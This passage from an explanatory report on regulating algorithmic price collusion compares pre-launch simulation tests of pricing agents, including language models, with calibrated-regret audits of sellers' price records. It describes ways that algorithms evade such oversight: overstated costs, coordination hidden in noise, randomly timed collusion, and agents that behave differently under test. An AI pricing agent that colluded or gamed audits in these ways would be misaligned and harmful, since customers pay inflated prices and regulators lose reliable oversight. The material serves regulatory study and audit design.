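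To decide which firm should make the change, the authority could simulate the two agents together and replace them one at a time. In the four-seller experiments in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, for example, replacing Gemini with DeepSeek in the market they shared would lower the average profit gain from 0.73 to 0.24, while replacing DeepSeek with Gemini would barely change it. Results varied widely between runs, but on these averages the firms using Gemini would have to make the change.

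## Auditing prices after deployment instead

An authority can also wait until an algorithm is in use and judge it by the prices it sets. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a statistical audit that needs only one seller's own records of prices and sales. The seller would have to keep passing the audit for as long as it used the algorithm.

Their case against simulated tests starts from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's point that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the inputs that a pricing algorithm may receive in use, and a dishonest developer could hide the ones that lead it to collude. Auditors don't have to choose inputs because the real market supplies them.

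### Regret and calibrated regret

The auditor looks back over T rounds and works out how much more the seller could have earned. If the seller had charged q in round t, its profit would have been

uₜ(q) = (q − c) × xₜ(q)

where c is its unit cost and xₜ(q) is what it would have sold at that price, given what its rivals charged in that round. Regret is the average gain from replacing all the prices it did charge, pₜ, with the best single price:

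regret = max over q of (1/T) × Σₜ [uₜ(q) − uₜ(pₜ)]

This calculation holds rivals' prices fixed, so a seller can't defend a high price by pointing to the price war that a cut would have started. If both sellers in the standard simulated market charge 1.78, each earns 32.3 a round. Either could have earned about 35.5 by charging 1.605, so each has a regret of 3.2. The auditor doesn't need to know whether fear of punishment or poor exploration kept the price high.

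A seller that changes its prices can collude and still have no regret. Hartline and colleagues therefore use calibrated regret, also called swap regret, which allows a different replacement for each price the seller charged:

calibrated regret = Σ over p of [ max over q of (1/T) × Σ over rounds at price p of (uₜ(q) − uₜ(p)) ]

In an invented example, a seller can charge $8, $9 or $10 for a unit that costs it $5, and ten shoppers arrive in each of 100 rounds. The auditor groups the rounds by the price charged and calculates the average profit for each group.

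| Price charged | Rounds | Units sold at $8, $9, $10 | Profit at $8 | Profit at $9 | Profit at $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 50 | 10, 9, 6 | $30 | $36 | $30 |
| $9 | 20 | 7, 6, 3 | $21 | $24 | $15 |
| $8 | 30 | 8, 3, 1 | $24 | $12 | $5 |

The seller earned an average of $27.00 a round. Charging $8 or $9 throughout would have earned $26.40, and charging $10 throughout would have earned $19.50, so its regret is −$0.60 a round. But in the 50 rounds when it charged $10, half of the total, it would have earned $6 more a round by charging $9. Its prices in the other rounds were the best available, so its calibrated regret is 0.5 × $6 = $3.00 a round, and the seller fails the audit if the limit is $2.

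Sellers may still set prices based on what they know about demand. A hotel that charges more on busy weekdays has no calibrated regret if each price is the best one for that day, even if every hotel nearby does the same.

If all sellers' calibrated regret shrinks to zero, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium of the single-round game. In such an equilibrium, no seller could gain by replacing one of its prices with another, given what rivals tend to charge when it charges that price. When products are identical, equilibrium prices are close to cost. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) proved that low ordinary regret alone does not rule out very high prices, although two common low-regret algorithms reached competitive prices in its simulations.

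### Estimating regret from one seller's records

When the seller charges $10, the auditor can't see how much it would have sold at $9 in the same round. To estimate this, the audit relies on randomness in the algorithm's prices. Before each round, the algorithm records a probability for every price and then draws one. Suppose it gives $9 a probability of 0.1, draws it and sells 9 units. The auditor enters 9/0.1 = 90 units for $9 in that round, and zero for $9 whenever the algorithm draws another price. Over 100 similar rounds, about ten entries are 90 and the rest are zero, so they average about 9, the correct figure.

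In the 2024 version, every price must have some chance of being chosen in every round. A firm can meet this requirement with any algorithm by sometimes picking a price at random. With three prices and a minimum probability of 5 per cent each, the firm would pick at random in 15 per cent of rounds.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops this requirement. If the algorithm could not have charged a certain price in a round, the auditor assumes that price would have sold as many units as the next lower price the algorithm could have charged. This is the assumption least favourable to the seller. Suppose that in the 50 rounds at $10 the algorithm could have charged $8 but not $9. The auditor would assume that $9 sells 10 units, as $8 does, and calculate a profit of $40 instead of $36. Calibrated regret would rise from $3 to $5.

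When the algorithm had zero probability of charging any lower price, the auditor assumes that a lower price would have won every customer. A language model that writes down one price each round would therefore fail the audit even if it were competitive, so its owner would have to add some random variation to its prices.

The auditor must also assume that sales never rise with price, that the seller's unit cost stays constant and that it lies within a known range. The auditor calculates calibrated regret for the costs in that range and takes the lowest result. The seller passes if

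lowest estimated regret + margin of error ≤ 2r

where r is the target level of regret. The margin is large when there are few data, so a seller can't pass merely because its records reveal too little.

The number of rounds that guarantees a reliable verdict is

T = 2 × ln(2k²/α) × (kM/r)² × (1/π + 1)²

where k is the number of prices, M is the largest possible revenue in a round, α is the accepted chance of error and π is the smallest probability the algorithm gives to any price it might draw. In the example, k is 3, M is $100 and r is $1. With α and π both at 0.05, T is about 467 million. A website that drew a new price a million times a day would need 15 months, while a shop that repriced every 15 minutes would need more than 13,000 years. Even a seller with an estimated regret of zero would need a quarter of those rounds before the margin was small enough for it to pass.

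The formula covers the worst case, and Hartline and colleagues list reducing the data requirement as an open problem. Their simulation gave informative estimates after a million rounds, although the formula would have required more than 600 trillion for the simulation's 19 prices and rare exploration. For now, the guarantee is useful in practice only in very busy online markets.

### What the audit can miss

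The audit's most serious weakness is that it depends on the seller's cost, which the seller may be able to overstate. If the seller in the example could plausibly claim a unit cost of $7 instead of $5, all its prices would count as the best available and its calibrated regret would be zero. Claiming $5.70 would be enough to bring its regret below the $2 limit.

The 2025 paper shows that this can happen without any deception. Two simple Q-learners with costs of 0.10 and 0.20 mostly ended up charging 0.60 and 0.65, while the most profitable competitive prices were 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was 0.012 at its true cost but 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. With a limit of 0.006, the seller would pass if the auditor considered a cost of 0.30 plausible. The authority would therefore have to examine the seller's accounts. The paper also suggests that suppliers of pricing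 software could be required to log the costs their customers enter.

Customers have already paid the high prices by the time a seller fails an audit. An audit over a long period can also miss a late rise in regret, because it averages regret over the whole period. Eleven months without regret followed by one month at $3 a round average out to $0.25, well within the $2 limit. Shorter periods would reveal the rise sooner but provide less data. According to Hartline and colleagues, Chassang and Ortner propose a preventive alternative, in which a monitoring program attached to the pricing algorithm keeps the algorithm's regret low while it runs.

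Passing the audit is also weak evidence of how the algorithm will behave in future, because the audit covers only what happened in that run. For example, an algorithm that flipped a coin at the start to decide whether to collude would pass if the coin told it to compete.

Sellers might also coordinate in ways that look like ordinary noise. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) considers groups of bidders who coordinate while each member's bids, viewed alone, have the same distribution as in a competitive market. If the auditor sets the limit high enough for honest but imperfect bidders to pass, the group passes too. The paper estimates that a coalition of five could take between 4.6 and 10.6 per cent of the seller's revenue, depending on how it measures the noise.

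The audit will also fail some sellers that are not colluding but price badly. Hartline and colleagues accept this because good algorithms are readily available, so in their view sellers have little business reason to use a bad one. Unlike a test based on profit gain, the audit would not mistake extreme overpricing for competition, because sellers that overprice have high regret.

### High prices without threats

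*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that a low-regret algorithm can end up charging high prices against a rival that never reacts to it. In the paper's basic model, two sellers offer identical products that cost nothing to make. A customer pays at most $1 and buys from the cheaper seller, so competition should push the price almost to zero.

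Suppose one seller uses a low-regret algorithm, and the other picks a random price between zero and $1 each round, with every price equally likely. If the learning seller charges p, its rival's price is higher with probability 1 − p, so the learning seller earns p(1 − p) on average. This profit is highest at 50 cents, so the algorithm settles there and earns an average of 25 cents a round. The random seller undercuts it half the time, at an average price of 25 cents, and so earns an average of 12.5 cents a round. Customers pay 37.5 cents on average, although neither seller has threatened the other.

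The random seller can earn more by choosing high prices more often. Suppose that it charges more than p with probability 1/(e × p), for every p from 1/e (about 37 cents) up to $1, where e is about 2.718. It then charges the full $1 in 37 per cent of rounds and less in the others. At any price in this range, the learning seller earns

p × 1/(e × p) = 1/e

or about 37 cents. A little extra weight on $1 makes the highest prices slightly more profitable for the learning seller, so it settles just below $1. The random seller undercuts it in the other 63 per cent of rounds and also earns about 37 cents a round. Customers pay about 74 cents, which agrees with the researchers' numerical results for lists of up to 200 prices.

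Neither seller has a reason to switch to another algorithm. The learning seller can't influence a rival that never reacts, and it already charges the best price against that rival's random mix of prices. The random seller could earn almost $1 a round by always undercutting, but only until the learning seller lowered its price. Against a learning seller with low calibrated regret, even a sophisticated algorithm can't earn noticeably more than a well-chosen random mix.

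Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices stay well above the competitive level, whatever mix of prices the rival uses, as long as it earns at least as much as it would by picking every price equally often. They conclude that banning threats would not be enough to prevent high prices.

The audit would still catch the random seller. With the learning seller pricing just below $1, the random seller could have earned nearly $1 a round but earned 37 cents, so its regret is about 63 cents. Hartline and colleagues make this point in reply, and add that prices can't stay high if both sellers have low calibrated regret. But an authority that audited only the learning seller would find nothing wrong.

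It is harder to say whether the random seller deserves a penalty. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* acknowledges that an auditor can't tell a seller that deliberately leads prices up from one that charges a high price out of ignorance. Aaron Roth, one of the researchers behind the result, told Quanta Magazine (*The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*, 2025) that one way to have regret is "just to be kind of dumb", which has not been illegal. Hartline would allow only algorithms with low calibrated regret, but concedes that this wouldn't prevent every bad outcome when those algorithms compete with people. A rule that covered only algorithms wouldn't apply to a shopkeeper who set the same random prices by hand.

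### Simulation and audit compared

| | Simulation before deployment | Audit after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before customers pay the agent's prices | After many rounds of real sales |
| Data needed | Demand, costs, and the rivals' software and settings | One seller's prices, price probabilities and sales, and a range for its costs |
| What it can miss | Untested rivals and conditions; agents that behave differently in tests | Overstated costs; coordination hidden in noise; high prices led by a seller outside the audit |
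| Who bears the cost | The firm or authority pays for the simulation | Customers pay any high prices in the meantime; the firm pays for records and random prices |

The audit's greatest advantage is that it needs no information about rivals' software or settings. It also tests something a firm can control, because a seller can keep its own calibrated regret low whatever its rivals do. Under the certification proposal, by contrast, a firm's agent could fail because of the rival chosen for the test.

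An audit also avoids a problem with laws that forbid algorithms from exchanging information even implicitly. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2026) proves that algorithms with low calibrated regret can't always avoid generating useful information about their opponents as they learn. A blanket ban could therefore rule out the algorithms that find competitive prices. The proof uses specially constructed games, so it doesn't show how often the problem would arise in real markets. The paper suggests legal protection for algorithms that pass tests on deployment data, along with closer scrutiny of shared suppliers.

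### Using a simulation to decide whom to watch

An authority could simulate each agent before launch and use the result to decide how closely to audit it. Firms whose agents reached high prices in the simulation would have to keep full records, add enough random prices for a reliable estimate and submit cost accounts. Other firms would face only occasional audits.

At the illustrative error rates from the validation section, the simulation would flag 235 of 1,000 agents, including 45 of the 50 that would collude. If the authority audited all the flagged agents and a random tenth of the rest, it would carry out about 312 audits. If those audits were perfectly accurate, they would catch 45 or 46 colluders, compared with about 16 if the authority chose the same number of agents at random. A harmless firm flagged by mistake would have to keep some records and would lose some sales, but it could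 still use its software.

The simulation could also include rivals that set random prices and never react. Before deployment, the authority could then identify an agent that passes every audit but is easy to lead to high prices, and it would know to audit that agent's competitors too.

Each audit would also provide data for checking the simulation. Without the random audits of unflagged agents, the authority would never learn how many colluders the simulation had missed. The scheme would still work poorly for small shops, whose sales might never provide enough data for a reliable audit. For them, the authority would have to rely more on the simulation or accept a less certain verdict.
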